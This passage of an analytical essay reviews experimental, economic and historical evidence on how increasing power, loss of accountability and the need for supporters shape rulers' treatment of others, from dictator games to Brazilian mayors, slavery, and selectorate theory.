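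The dictator effect seemed to grow with the logarithm of the ratio between the stakes. The fitted line is d = −0.048 + 0.243 × log₁₀(ratio), so a hundredfold increase in stakes gives a medium effect of 0.44, and a large effect of 0.8 needs an increase of well over a thousandfold. The evidence for this slope is weak. The correlation is significant only in a one-sided test (p = .045), and the two dictator comparisons with the largest ratio, both by the same researchers with 45 participants each, gave effects of 1.10 and −0.10.

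The world produces more than $100 trillion worth of goods and services a year, about five trillion times the median high stake of $20. Extrapolating the formula to that ratio gives an effect of three standard deviations. Dictators give about 28% of the stake on average, so if the standard deviation were 20 percentage points, the average gift from someone dividing the world's output would be minus 32%. Dictators in an ordinary game can't give a negative amount, so the effect must level off at some point. The experiments used stakes far too small to show where.

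### Wants that can be satisfied

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, the economist Keynes (1930) divided human needs into those people feel whatever their neighbours have and those they feel only because they want to be above their neighbours. He thought people could soon satisfy the first kind, but that the second "may indeed be insatiable".

Each additional dollar seems to add less to happiness as people get richer, but still to add something. An influential study by Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton found that day-to-day happiness stopped rising at a household income of about $75,000. Matthew Killingsworth's *Experienced well-being rises with income* (2021), with 1.7 million reports from 33,391 employed Americans, found no such plateau. Happiness rose linearly with the logarithm of income, so doubling income from $50,000 to $100,000 was associated with the same gain as doubling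 it from $200,000 to $400,000. His *Money and Happiness* (2024) found that the upward trend continued among very wealthy people.

Kahneman and Killingsworth later reconciled their results by arguing that happiness flattens past an income of $100,000, but only among the unhappiest fifth of people. Arslan (2024), in *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated*, objects that they took this threshold from the older study instead of estimating it from the newer data. The plateau in happiness is still open to dispute after well over a million reports, so a few hundred leaders in a money game will not settle whether the effect of power levels off. None of these studies measured what people would do to others to double their income again.

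When asked directly, most people say they want a limited amount of money. Bain and Bongiorno (2022), in *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants*, asked 7,860 people how much money they would have in their absolutely ideal life. In 86% of the countries, most people chose $10 million or less. But between 8% and 39%, depending on the country, wanted as much as they could get, and these people tended to value power and success. If such people are also more likely to seek power, the average person's wants are a poor guide to a ruler's. The survey also couldn't measure wants above $100 billion, which was the highest answer available, according to CUSP's *Is modern economics built on a lie?*

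In Guinote's account, the goals that come with a job or with the holder's character tend to take priority over food, sex and other enjoyments. A ruler with every comfort could still be working hard toward those goals, so money may be the wrong thing to ask about when judging where the effect levels off.

The philosopher Bertrand Russell thought that no amount of power would satisfy the desire for it. His Nobel lecture, *What Desires Are Politically Important?* (Russell, 1950), contrasts people with a boa constrictor, which sleeps after a meal until it needs another. He names four desires that can't be satisfied: acquisitiveness, rivalry, vanity and love of power. He says love of power grows with use, and that it leads more readily to inflicting pain than to permitting pleasure because it shows itself in making people do what they would rather not do. His evidence is a set of anecdotes, including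 one about wealthy ladies who increasingly enjoyed ordering their servants about as they got older.

Russell also says that only omnipotence could fully satisfy the love of power. Unchecked global power might satisfy a ruler who wanted only to possess power, but one who enjoyed using it would need to keep overruling people. *Power and Choice* offers some support for the first possibility. It proposes that people want power for the same reason they want choice, which is to feel in control of their own lives. Someone with unchecked power already has all the choice there is, so they might not want more power.

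Whether other wants level off depends on what the ruler is trying to achieve. Rivalry might end once nobody was left to compete with, unless the ruler started to compare himself with the dead. Revenge has an end if he wants to punish only the people who wronged him, but not if he adds their families and everyone who failed to help. A doctrine may describe a definite world that a ruler might finish building, but until then he would have a reason to interfere with everybody who lived differently.

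### Why a ceiling on conduct doesn't cap harm

Even if power stopped changing people at a modest level, a more powerful person could still do far more harm. Expected harm can be written as

H = p × N × h

where p is the probability of a harmful choice, N is the number of people it reaches and h is the harm to each. As an illustration, start with the Swiss leaders who had three followers and four options, for whom p was .78. Assume that a harmful choice reaches everyone under the leader's control and that h never changes.

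| Probability of a harmful choice | People it reaches | Expected number of people harmed |
|---|---|---|
| .78 | 3 | 2.3 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| .78 | 8 billion | 6.2 billion |
| 1 | 8 billion | 8 billion |
| .01 | 8 billion | 80 million |

Raising the probability of harm from .78 to 1 multiplies expected harm by less than 1.3, while raising the number of people affected from three to eight billion multiplies it by more than two billion. To keep expected harm at the laboratory level, the probability would have to fall to about one in 3.4 billion. A ruler could therefore be far less likely than a Swiss business student to cause harm and still be expected to harm many more people.

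The Munich experiment shows the same thing with real payments. Deciders treated forty payers almost exactly as they treated six, but the payers' combined loss rose from about 35 tokens to 227.

The assumption of equal harm per person could be wrong in either direction. If a ruler's misconduct took a fixed total, as the antisocial option did, greater reach would not increase the total harm. Taking $1.12 from each person, as leaders with three followers did when they chose the antisocial option, would raise almost $9 billion from the whole world without ruining anyone. But a ruler can also imprison or starve people, and h, the harm per person, would then be far larger than a university would allow in an experiment.

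Reach multiplies the effects of good decisions too. A ruler who made everyone on Earth slightly better off would do more good than any laboratory leader could. The formula counts only harm, so it can't show whether such a ruler would be good or bad on balance. It does show that the consequences won't necessarily stay small just because conduct levels off as power grows.

### A ruler who wants little

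The optimistic argument from satiation is that a ruler of the world could have everything he wanted for himself and hardly anyone would notice the cost. The arithmetic is right. Even $100 billion, the top answer in Bain and Bongiorno's survey, is about a thousandth of what the world produces in a year. A ruler who took that much every year could leave 99.9% to everyone else without giving up anything he cared about.

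But a ruler with no use for the rest might still take it. In some of the Munich games, the decider earned nothing from the good and lost nothing by providing none of it. With forty payers, students still provided 3.40 units on average, about 40% less than the average of 5.68 when deciders earned a token for each unit. Those 3.40 units took 136 tokens from the payers to give one poor participant 3.40. These deciders seem to have wanted to help the person they could picture, and a ruler with a favourite region or cause could make the same mistake without being greedy.

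Russell's historical example is Friedrich von Holstein, who by his account controlled German foreign policy from 1890 to 1906. Holstein lived in a slum and refused invitations to court, saying he had no court dress. He knew secrets that let him blackmail the Chancellor and many of the Kaiser's friends. Although he could have used them to get rich, he used them to make the German Empire follow the foreign policy he preferred.

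## When the other side cannot refuse at all

In some bargaining experiments, the effect of power reverses rather than leveling off. People offer less and less as their partner loses power, then offer more once the partner has none and cannot refuse. This reversal is the clearest laboratory evidence of a qualitative break.

### A refusal that costs less and less

In an ordinary ultimatum game, one player (the allocator) proposes a division, and if the recipient refuses it, neither gets anything. In 1996 Ramzi Suleiman varied the recipient's power in a version called the delta game, where a refusal multiplies both shares by a number δ between 0 and 1. Suppose the allocator keeps 70 chips out of 100 and offers 30. If δ is 0, a refusal leaves both players with nothing, as in the ordinary game. If δ is 0.9, it leaves them with 63 and 27. If δ is 1, a refusal changes nothing, so the game is a dictator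 game.

Suleiman found that offers tended to fall as δ rose, as they should if allocators are afraid of a refusal. Let x be the offer and r the probability that the recipient refuses it. The threat of refusal then costs the allocator, on average,

r × (1 − δ) × (100 − x)

chips. For an allocator who keeps 70 and is sure to meet a refusal, that comes to 70 chips when δ is 0, 7 when it is 0.9 and none when it is 1. The cost shrinks steadily, so an allocator who thought about nothing else would offer a powerless recipient slightly less than an almost powerless one.

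In *Less power or powerless?* (2008), Handgraaf, van Dijk and colleagues found that allocators in a modified ultimatum game lowered their offers as the balance of power shifted in their favour, but raised them when the recipient was completely powerless. The researchers traced the rise to allocators feeling responsible for a recipient who could do nothing. But recipients wanted more power rather than less, and expected to do especially badly if they had none.

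Eric van Dijk and Riël Vermunt reported something similar in 2000, in an article subtitled *Sometimes It Pays to Be Powerless*. They made each chip worth twice as much to the allocator as to the recipient. When recipients in an ultimatum game knew this, allocators often gave them twice as many chips as they kept, so that both earned the same. When recipients didn't know, allocators offered less, and many split the chips equally, which looked fair but left the allocator with twice the money. In a dictator game, where recipients could not refuse and allocators therefore had no need to look fair, allocators did not exploit the recipients' ignorance in this way.

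### How a fitted line misses the end

*Social value orientations and the strategic use of fairness in ultimatum bargaining* (van Dijk, De Cremer and Handgraaf, 2004) reports averages for two steps on this scale. Students at Leiden University first chose nine times between ways of dividing points with a stranger, such as 500 each, or 560 for themselves and 300 for the other. The researchers used the answers to sort 160 of them into 89 "prosocials", who mostly preferred equal and large joint outcomes, and 71 "proselfs", who mostly preferred to earn more or to come out ahead. Each student then divided 100 chips, with δ at either 0 or 0.9. The last column of the table gives the value for a recipient with no power at all, found by extending a straight line through the two averages.

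| | Average offer, δ = 0 | Average offer, δ = 0.9 | Straight-line prediction, δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All allocators | 47.3 | 38.7 | 37.7 |
| Proselfs | 45.8 | 31.7 | 30.2 |
| Prosocials | 48.4 | 44.8 | 44.4 |

Any curve that keeps falling, straight or not, predicts an offer below 38.7 for a powerless recipient. If these students, facing such a recipient, had behaved like the allocators Handgraaf and colleagues studied, they would have raised their offer, and every such curve would get the direction of the last step wrong. That step covers only a tenth of the scale, so by King and Zeng's test the prediction lies barely outside the data. It would still fail, because the last step takes away the recipient's ability to refuse. Van Dijk and colleagues had left that case out because, they noted, one could argue that it is no longer a game.

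A researcher who compared only a full veto with no veto would miss the low offers made when the veto is partial, and might conclude that the recipient's power hardly matters. If something similar happens in politics, the people worst placed under a new ruler would be those who can still obstruct him a little, and they could be in more danger while he is approaching total power than after he has it.

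The averages also hide a large difference between people. The proselfs cut their offers by 14 chips when the recipient became weak, while the prosocials' cut of less than 4 could have been due to chance. The proselfs made their cut even though they expected recipients to be much less satisfied with the lower offers. Yet fear of refusal can't explain everything they gave away. With δ at 0.9, an allocator who offered nothing and was refused would still keep 90 chips, but the average proself settled for 68.

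The spread of offers matters more than the average for predicting how a single ruler would behave. When recipients become completely powerless, the average offer could rise because most people become more generous, even as a minority take more than before. A world ruled by one of that minority would be worse off despite the higher average.

### Whether the rise is reliable

A later experiment found at most a weak version of the same pattern. In van Dijk, Makagonova and colleagues (2017), *Deterrence-based trust in bargaining*, 156 students learned that another participant had trusted them to divide 60 chips instead of dividing 20 himself. That participant could then reject the division, with δ at 0, 0.5 or 1.

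| | δ = 0 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips students gave to the person who trusted them | 27.8 | 25.4 | 27.7 |
| Chips that people in that person's position expected | 24.0 | 21.8 | 16.4 |
| Students' concern about rejection (1 to 7) | 4.9 | 4.4 | 3.1 |

The first row dips in the middle, but the differences are small enough that they could be due to chance (p = .15). Students who couldn't be overruled gave just as much, even though they worried much less about rejection. The expectations in the middle row come from a separate group of 84 students, who thought they would do badly without a say and were mostly wrong. However, being trusted may have created an obligation that a ruler who seized power would not have.

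Other results give reason to doubt that people are very generous to recipients with no power. Dictators give about 28% on average, which is less than the Leiden students offered recipients who had almost no power. Robert Forsythe and colleagues compared the two games directly in 1994 and found that dictators gave less than ultimatum proposers offered when the money was real, but that the two groups behaved much alike when it was imaginary. These results don't contradict a rise in generosity between an almost powerless recipient and a powerless one, but they suggest that the powerless can still receive much less than an equal share. The evidence for the rise also comes largely from one group of collaborating psychologists, and the 100 chips in the 2004 experiment were worth about four dollars.

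Another difficulty for the responsibility explanation is that power doesn't reliably make people feel responsible. In *A matter of focus*, Scholl, Sassenberg and colleagues (2017) asked students to spend a few minutes writing about a good thing that had happened either to themselves or to somebody else. The students then imagined working on an unrelated company event, as the manager or as an assistant. Among those who had written about somebody else, managers felt considerably more responsible than assistants (6.6 against 5.1 on a nine-point scale). Among those who had written about themselves, the gap was only 0.5 and could have been chance.

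An allocator in a laboratory can easily think about her partner because she has only one partner and one decision to make, while someone in charge of a large organisation has many other things to think about. Even close contact may not be enough to make powerful people feel concern for someone. In the face-to-face conversations that *Power, distress, and compassion* describes, participants told each other about experiences that had made them suffer. Those who generally felt more powerful responded with less distress and less compassion. They read the other person's emotions about as well as anyone else, but seemed less interested in getting close to them. The researchers measured this sense of power and didn't assign it, so the weaker concern for others may have come before the sense of power.

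### Different conduct with the same values

People may make a good offer because they fear refusal, because they care about the recipient, or both. If power removes only the fear, it changes what people can get away with but not what they value.

Ciampaglia, Lozano and Helbing (2014), in *Power and Fairness in a Generalized Ultimatum Game*, tried to observe the two separately. Pairs of students in Zurich had to split the task of adding up 300 pairs of numbers, and the total rose to 600 if the responder refused the proposed split. The researchers varied how the extra work was divided between the two players. In the version with a weak responder, a proposer could offer to do 30 sums and leave 270 to the responder. The responder could punish the proposer by refusing, but the proposer would then have to do 270 sums and the responder 330. Afterwards all the students could give part of their 17-franc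 fee to the Red Cross, and they stayed anonymous even to the experimenters.

In the 98 completed games, the balance of power accounted for 19% of the variation in offers. It had no detectable effect on donations, which about a third of the participants made. Ciampaglia and colleagues suggest that concern for others may not depend on the balance of power.

That is more than the data can support. With about thirty games in each version, and most people giving nothing, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect on donations. The Red Cross was also not under anyone's power in the game, and someone who bullies his employees may still give generously to charity. Greater power also can't fully explain the selfish offers, because proposers offered to do less work in both unequal versions than in the balanced one, including the version where the inequality was against them.

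An experiment with people who had at least €1 million in the bank also supports this reading. They gave more to a low-income participant who had to accept their decision than to one who could refuse it. Fear of punishment can't explain the larger gifts, because the recipient had no way to punish them. Perhaps the millionaires saw the exchange as a negotiation when the other person could refuse, and so gave no more than they had to, but saw it as charity when refusal was impossible. But the sums were trivial to them, and the recipient was obviously poorer. A ruler deciding whether to give up territory, or the ability to silence critics, would be parting with something he cared about.

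There is also evidence that power changes values. In *Interplay between different forms of power and meritocratic considerations shapes fairness perceptions*, Lois and Riedl (2022) had pairs of people bargain over 100 units they had earned together. If they failed to agree, either both received 35 units or one received 60 and the other 10. Proposers with the 60-unit fallback kept about 8.5 units more than those with the 35-unit fallback. Powerful participants also reported that a larger share for themselves was fair.

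One could defend the powerful participants, since somebody who can walk away with 60 units has an ordinary reason to ask for at least 60. Lois and Riedl therefore ran another version in which a computer made the same bargaining choices on people's behalf. These participants had the same fallbacks and saw the same behaviour, but had done nothing that needed an excuse. Lois and Riedl conclude from the comparison that powerful people adjust their idea of fairness to fit what they have done, and that powerless people don't.

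This would matter a great deal in Bendahan and colleagues' model, where a leader feels discomfort only about what she takes above the norm, n. Suppose n is 10 and she takes 15. If she then persuades herself that 15 was fair, she can take 15 again without discomfort, and taking 20 will bother her only as much as taking 15 did at first. Her conduct can get steadily worse even if breaking a norm bothers her as much as it always did. Other people may reinforce this shift. In a series of experiments with about 3,000 participants, people judged the same refusal to do an unpleasant task as less acceptable when it came from the party with less bargaining power.

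### When taking is possible and looking is optional

The recipient in an ordinary dictator game is powerless but has nothing to lose. In a 2007 experiment, the economist John List gave recipients something to lose. Everyone received $5, and dictators had another $5 that they could share. When dictators could only share or keep the extra money, 71% gave something. When they could also take $1 from the recipient, only 35% gave something. When they could take the recipient's whole $5, 10% gave something, and the average dictator took about half of the recipient's money.

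Nicholas Bardsley found in 2008 that dictators in his experiments, too, gave less when they could also take from the other person. He suspected that dictators are generous partly because they try to work out what the experimenter wants. If every option is an amount to give, the task appears to be about giving, and someone who gives nothing has failed at it. When taking is also possible, leaving the other person alone looks decent.

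So how generously a powerful person treats a powerless recipient depends heavily on what else the powerful person could do. List and Bardsley didn't include recipients with a little power, so their results can't show whether generosity would still rise at the last step if the powerful person could also take from the recipient. They do show that any rise would start from a much lower level. A ruler of the world could take everything his subjects have, and if he compared a heavy tax with that, he might consider it generous.

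Dictators are also less fair when they can avoid learning how their choice affects the other person. Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang (2007) offered some dictators a choice between $6 for themselves with $1 for the other person, and $5 for each. About three quarters chose the equal split. Other dictators saw only their own payments of $6 and $5. The $6 option was equally likely to give the other person $1 or $5, and they could click a button to find out which, at no cost. Of these dictators, 44% didn't click, and most of those took the $6. They may have been willing to give up a dollar if they had known that the other person would otherwise get only $1.

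This affects responsibility as much as greed. An allocator facing one powerless partner has to decide what happens to that person, but a ruler can set a total for grain exports without asking which villages it will empty. Nobody could force him to find out, and officials or machines could carry out the whole policy without telling him the details.

### Masters and guards

Some people have held nearly total power over a few others, under slavery and in concentration camps. They often used it with a cruelty that no dictator game could reveal.

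In *Slavery and Social Death* (1982), the sociologist Orlando Patterson compares slave societies from antiquity to the nineteenth century. He defines slavery as "the permanent, violent domination of natally alienated and generally dishonored persons". He calls enslaved people natally alienated because they had no claims of birth that others had to respect. A master could sell a woman's children, and she had no right as their mother to object. The community also saw her as having no honour, so it treated an injury to her as, at most, an injury to her owner.

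A North Carolina case shows what this meant in law. John Mann had hired an enslaved woman named Lydia from her owner. When she ran from a whipping, he shot and wounded her, and a jury convicted him of assault. The state's supreme court overturned the conviction in 1829. Judge Thomas Ruffin admitted he found the principle harsh, but held that the master's power "must be absolute", because a slave who could appeal to anyone else would not fully obey. Lydia had about as little power to punish Mann as the recipient in a dictator game has to punish the dictator.

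The sociologist Wolfgang Sofsky argues in *The Order of Terror* (1993) that the power of the SS in the concentration camps was different in kind from a tyrant's. A tyrant normally uses violence to get obedience, so people can partly protect themselves by obeying. In the camps, a prisoner who followed every rule could still be beaten or killed, and a guard hardly needed a reason. The SS also gave some prisoners authority over others. These prisoners could lose their position at any time, and often their lives with it, and many treated other prisoners brutally to keep it.

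These cases show that the other side's complete powerlessness is not enough to make the powerful feel responsible. They don't show that total power always produces cruelty. Patterson found that masters freed slaves fairly often in some societies and almost never in others, although the basic relation was the same. The outcome must depend on the conditions under which power is held, and several of those conditions were missing in the laboratory.

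The most important difference is probably how the powerful person regards the victim. The recipients in the bargaining experiments were fellow students, or strangers whom the allocator had no reason to despise. The SS taught guards that prisoners were enemies of the German people, and slaveholding societies treated the enslaved as people without honour. Someone who believes that another person has no claim on him won't feel more responsible because that person is helpless. He may even take the helplessness as proof of inferiority. An ideology can also make cruelty a duty, so that a guard who feels pity regards it as a weakness to overcome. A ruler of the world could hold both beliefs, because neither requires a superior or an enemy.

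Guards also had to think about other powerful people. In a bargaining experiment where two people divided money between themselves and a powerless third, the two put fairness to each other first, and gave the third person a share only if both were willing to give the same amount. Something similar could happen among guards who wanted their comrades' respect and their officers' approval. Even a camp commandant had superiors. The SS executed Karl-Otto Koch, who had run Buchenwald, in April 1945 after one of its own courts convicted him in a case that involved embezzlement and the murder of prisoners who could have exposed him. A ruler of the world would have no superiors, which would remove one motive for harshness but also one check on it.

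Masters had reason to fear the people they ruled. In late eighteenth-century Jamaica, enslaved people outnumbered whites by roughly ten to one, and planters used public torture and mutilation partly to deter revolt. A ruler whom nobody could overthrow would not need to terrify people to prevent revolt, so this motive for cruelty could disappear.

Sofsky argues that concentration camp prisoners were not slaves, because a slave had a price. An owner who worked a slave to death lost what he had paid, which gave him some reason to keep slaves alive, though plenty of owners in the Caribbean accepted the loss. The SS had paid nothing for its prisoners and could usually replace them, so guards lost very little when one died. A ruler whose machines did all the work would have similarly little to lose from anyone's death.

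## Accountability and the need for supporters

A prisoner at Buchenwald had no power over a guard, but the guard's officers did. Many powerful people are in a similar position. Their subordinates can't refuse them, but someone else, such as a boss, a judge or an army, can still punish or remove them. Researchers have studied what people do as such overseers get weaker.

### Having to explain a decision

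Rus, van Knippenberg and van Knippenberg (2012), in *Leader power and self-serving behavior*, tested whether accountability changes how power affects people. In one experiment, 82 business students each believed they were leading three others, who didn't exist, through a survival puzzle over a computer network. Some leaders could fire and reprimand their subordinates, and the rest could only give feedback. Half the leaders then read that the experimenter would interview them about how they reached their next decision, which was how to divide 420 points between themselves and the team. Each point a leader kept was another ticket in a lottery for €50 prizes.

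| Points the leader kept | Expected an interview | Expected no interview |
|---|---|---|
| Could fire and reprimand | 121 | 149 |
| Could only give feedback | 124 | 125 |

An equal share was 105 points, so all four groups took extra, but only the leaders who could fire people and expected no interview took much more. Among leaders with that power, expecting an interview reduced the amount taken by 28 points, with a 95% interval from 12 to 44. Among the others, it made almost no difference. Rus and colleagues had expected this because they thought people with little power are already careful about how they act.

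The interview was a very mild threat. Leaders were told that the experimenter didn't care how they divided the points, only why, and nobody could take the points back afterwards. If so little accountability is enough to restrain people, most of the effect of power may appear only when there is no accountability at all. But there were only about twenty leaders in each group, so the experiment is better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size.

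What people have to answer for also seems to matter. In three studies of people investing other people's money, power made investors more self-serving, but having to justify how they made a decision, rather than how it turned out, curbed this effect. A dictator's generals, if they hold him to account at all, mostly do so for results. They care whether they get their money, and may prefer not to know where it came from.

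Outside the laboratory, power and accountability tend to come together. Rus and colleagues surveyed 166 British managers and supervisors, and those who felt more powerful also felt more accountable (a correlation of .44). Across the whole group, feeling powerful had almost no relation to self-serving behaviour such as taking credit for a subordinate's work. Among managers who felt powerful, however, those who felt accountable reported less of it. The managers rated themselves, so some probably rated themselves too favourably. Even so, the survey suggests that studies of ordinary office-holders need careful interpretation, because if promotion brings both a bigger budget and more auditors, the auditors may be the reason an office-holder behaves well.

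Hoeft and Mill (2024), in *Abuse of power*, removed formal accountability and varied how much damage the powerful person could do. They put 384 people in Bonn into groups of four for thirty rounds. In each round, everyone received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into a common fund. Each token in the fund paid half a token to every member, so contributing raised the group's total earnings but lowered the contributor's own. One member, picked at random, could then destroy the others' earnings at no personal cost. Nobody could punish or replace that member.

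The weaker punishers could destroy 30 tokens a round, which was already enough to ensure that none of the other three members gained by contributing nothing. The stronger ones could destroy 120, enough to leave everybody else with nothing regardless of what they had done. Hoeft and Mill counted it as abuse when a punisher fined somebody who had contributed more than the punisher had. They measured its size as the gap between the punisher's own contribution and the highest contribution among the people he fined. In half the groups, the others could see what each member had contributed, including the punisher. In the other half, they saw only the total.

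| Average abuse, in tokens | Others saw only the total | Others saw each contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Punisher could destroy 30 | 7.2 | 5.8 |
| Punisher could destroy 120 | 8.5 | 4.0 |

Overall, 83% of the punishers abused their power at least once. When punishers could hide, average abuse was not clearly higher among the stronger ones, but it grew faster, by about 0.17 tokens a round compared with 0.07 among the weaker ones. The extra 90 tokens had no practical use, since 30 were enough to make people contribute, but having them seems to have made punishers bolder as the game went on.

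The right-hand column is more surprising. Hoeft and Mill had expected stronger punishers to care less about being seen, but being seen roughly halved their abuse and had no clear effect on weaker punishers' average abuse. One explanation is that people who are both very powerful and visible start to feel responsible, much as allocators seemed to do when their partner was completely powerless. The result needs replication because nobody predicted it and each version had only 24 groups. Visibility would also be an unreliable protection against a ruler of the world, who could decide what his subjects see.

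### Mayors who can't run again

Brazilian mayors can serve at most two terms in a row. In 2003 the federal government began to choose municipalities by lottery and send auditors to find out what had happened to federal money there. The lottery stopped politicians from directing the auditors to their enemies' towns. *Electoral Accountability and Corruption* (Ferraz and Finan, 2011) used the auditors' reports to compare mayors who could still be re-elected with mayors who couldn't. Both groups had the same legal powers, so the main difference was whether voters could remove them at the next election.

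Ferraz and Finan found that mayors who could run again misappropriated 27% less than mayors in their last term, which means that last-term mayors took about 37% more. *Electoral Accountability and Corruption in Local Governments* (Ferraz and Finan, 2007), an earlier version of the study, reported that the misappropriated share was 57% higher in the last term. Both estimates are large, given how much else about the office stays the same.

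A second-term mayor differs from a first-term mayor in other ways too. He has had four more years to learn how to steal, which would exaggerate the effect of the term limit. He has also won re-election, and if voters tend to throw out thieves, he should be more honest than average, which would hide some of that effect. Ferraz and Finan tried to account for these differences by comparing second-term mayors with first-term mayors who went on to win again, or who had held office before, and the gap remained.

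The effect was stronger where people had less access to information and where courts were less likely to punish a corrupt mayor, which suggests that one check can partly substitute for another. Suppose, for example, that elections and courts each independently deter half of would-be thieves. With both checks in place, a quarter steal. Without elections, half do, and without courts as well, all do. Removing the second check therefore adds twice as many thieves as removing the first. If real checks work like this, studies in which officials lose one check but keep several others will underestimate the effect of losing the last one.

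Mayors in their last term still had several reasons to limit corruption. Judges could convict them, federal auditors could inspect their towns at any time, and they could sit out one term and run again or seek higher office. Economists who later studied the same audit programme estimated that it reduced corruption by about R$567,000 a year per municipality, in towns that received an average of R$15 million a year in federal transfers. In terms of the five components of power, Ferraz and Finan measured the effect of reducing one person's risk of removal by one group, the voters, for four years.

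Brazil also offers a test of what happens when officials control more money. The federal government pays each municipality a transfer that jumps at certain population thresholds, so a town just above a threshold gets noticeably more than a town just below it, although the two hardly differ otherwise. Economists call comparing such towns a regression discontinuity design, and it approximates an experiment that hands out money at random. In *The Political Resource Curse*, Brollo, Nannicini and colleagues (2013) found that larger transfers increased the corruption that auditors observed and lowered the average education of mayoral candidates.

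The extra money gave mayors more options without giving them many more people to govern. In that respect it resembles the fourth option in the Swiss money game, which raised the maximum a leader could take. But some of the rise in corruption in Brazil may have occurred because richer town halls attracted worse candidates. If so, the effect of the same money on a given mayor would be smaller than the overall rise.

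The transfers also seem to have weakened voters' control over mayors. Todesco, who summarised an earlier version of the study for Bocconi University, reports that incumbents became more likely to win re-election even though they were stealing more. Brollo and colleagues explain this with a model in which voters judge a mayor's ability by the services they receive. A mayor with a larger budget can steal part of it and still provide enough to look competent. So an increase in what an official could do also made him harder to remove, although the election rules had not changed. The components of power can strengthen each other, and estimating the effect of each one separately and adding them up will miss this.

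### When one man takes over a dictatorship

Dictators differ in how much they depend on their colleagues. A junta or ruling party can sometimes overrule or replace its leader, until he fills the important posts with people who owe their careers to him. In 2020 the political scientist Erica Frantz and three coauthors studied how repression changes when one leader gains power in this way. They used a measure of personal rule based partly on whether the leader personally controls the security services, whether he decides who gets high office, and whether he promotes officers for their loyalty.

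Researchers found that repression rises as a dictator gathers power into his own hands. Because they measured this concentration of power each year, they could compare a dictatorship with itself at an earlier date. That makes it harder to argue that personal dictators merely happen to rule more violent countries.

Something else could still have caused both changes. A leader who discovers a plot may purge his colleagues and arrest his opponents in the same month, so the plot causes both the concentration of power and the repression. He may also repress more because he fears the people he has pushed aside, in which case a ruler with nobody to fear might behave differently. The study does show that, among real dictatorships, a leader's loss of colleagues who could restrain him is associated with more violence.

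The American political scientist R. J. Rummel thought the relation held over the whole range from democracy to total control. In *Death by Government* (1994) he adapted Acton's dictum to read "Power kills; absolute Power kills absolutely." He estimated that governments murdered about 169 million people between 1900 and 1987, not counting soldiers killed in battle. He attributed about 138 million of these to totalitarian governments, 29 million to authoritarian ones and 2 million to democracies.

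Those numbers are shaky. For each case, Rummel collected published estimates of uneven quality, set a low and a high figure, and picked a value in between. If the high estimates came from propaganda or exiles' guesses, some of the error ended up in his total. The historian Tomislav Dulić found that this had badly inflated the figure for Tito's Yugoslavia. Rummel held Stalin responsible for about 43 million deaths. The historian Timothy Snyder, drawing on research in archives opened after the Soviet Union collapsed, estimated that Stalin deliberately killed about six million people, or nine million including deaths he should have foreseen.

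The death toll also depends on what counts as murder. Rummel at first left out the famine that followed Mao's Great Leap Forward. In 2005 he decided that Mao had knowingly let people starve, and he added 38 million deaths, more than he had attributed to all the century's authoritarian governments combined.

Even by much lower estimates, the governments that killed the most people were still dictatorships with very few internal checks. But Rummel's categories are too broad to support his dictum, because they don't show what happens as power becomes absolute. The Soviet Union remained totalitarian in his sense after Stalin died in 1953, yet Stalin's successors killed far fewer people. They held the same offices in the same one-party state, but their colleagues could remove them, as they removed Nikita Khrushchev in 1964. Rummel's category does not capture this difference. Raw totals also reflect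 the enormous populations of China and the Soviet Union, not only how inclined their rulers were to kill.

In a 2003 study, the political scientist Barbara Harff examined 126 wars and collapses of government between 1955 and 1997 to see which led to genocide or political mass murder. Autocracy, in which a government faces few checks, made these more likely. So did greater upheaval, a history of earlier mass killings, and an elite whose ideology left no place for some group of people.

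### The price of support

Besides facing people who might punish him, a ruler needs people to help him, and they have to get something in return. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three other political scientists built a theory on this in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). In their theory, a ruler stays in office as long as enough of the right people support him. These supporters, his winning coalition, are roughly the voters who make up his majority in a democracy, and may be a few dozen officers in a military dictatorship. He draws them from the selectorate, the larger pool of people who could in principle belong to a coalition. He spends part of the taxes he collects on holding their support and keeps the rest for himself.

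Suppose the budget is 100 a year and there are 100 people in the pool. A rival promises to divide his whole first-year budget among the supporters he needs, which gives each of them 2 if he needs 50 and 20 if he needs only 5. After that year, he will pay no more than he has to, and he will choose his permanent supporters again from the pool. A person who defected to him would then have a 50% chance of a place if he needs 50 people and 5% if he needs 5.

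Say that supporters look three years ahead. Somebody who stays loyal gets the ruler's usual payment, g, three times. Somebody who defects gets the rival's large payment once and then, in each of the other two years, only a chance of g. With 50 supporters, the smallest payment that keeps them loyal satisfies

3g = 2 + 2 × 0.5 × g

which gives g = 1. With 5 supporters the equation becomes

3g = 20 + 2 × 0.05 × g

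and g is about 6.9. The table adds a ruler who needs only one supporter.

| Supporters needed | Rival's offer to each | Chance of a place later | Payment to each | Total payments | Left for the ruler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 50% | 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 5 | 20 | 5% | 6.9 | 34.5 | 65.5 |
| 1 | 100 | 1% | 33.6 | 33.6 | 66.4 |

Each of the five supporters gets almost seven times as much as each of the fifty, but the five cost the ruler less in total, because a defector would probably lose his place for good. The theory therefore predicts that a ruler with a small coalition and a large pool will have loyal supporters and a lot of money left over.

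A ruler can also pay his supporters with things that everybody gets. Suppose that clean water for the whole country costs 40 a year and is worth 1 to each person who lives there. A ruler who owes 50 people 1 each can give them water instead of money and save 10. A ruler with five supporters would save only 5 by spending 40, so he leaves the water as it is. Everyone else in the country drinks clean water in one case and dirty water in the other, although neither ruler cares about them at all. (The full theory is more complicated, because a defector would still have the water. Public goods therefore buy less loyalty than money does, and leaders with large coalitions lose office more often.)

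Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that countries with large coalitions provide more public goods. But most of those countries are also democracies, so it's hard to say whether coalition size matters apart from democracy. Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone argued in 2008 that the original statistics handled this problem wrongly and that many of the results disappear once the error is corrected. The theory is most useful here as a clear account of one mechanism, whose assumptions we can check one by one.

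Bueno de Mesquita often illustrates the need for supporters with Leopold II, who was king of the Belgians and, from 1885 to 1908, also personally owned the Congo. In Belgium he had to work with a parliament, and during his reign the country restricted child labour and gave all adult men the vote. In the Congo he needed the support of little more than a private army and some company agents, whom he could pay from the rubber and ivory they forced people to collect. His agents took hostages, burned villages and killed people who failed to deliver enough. Nobody knows how many died, since there was no census, but historians generally think it was millions.

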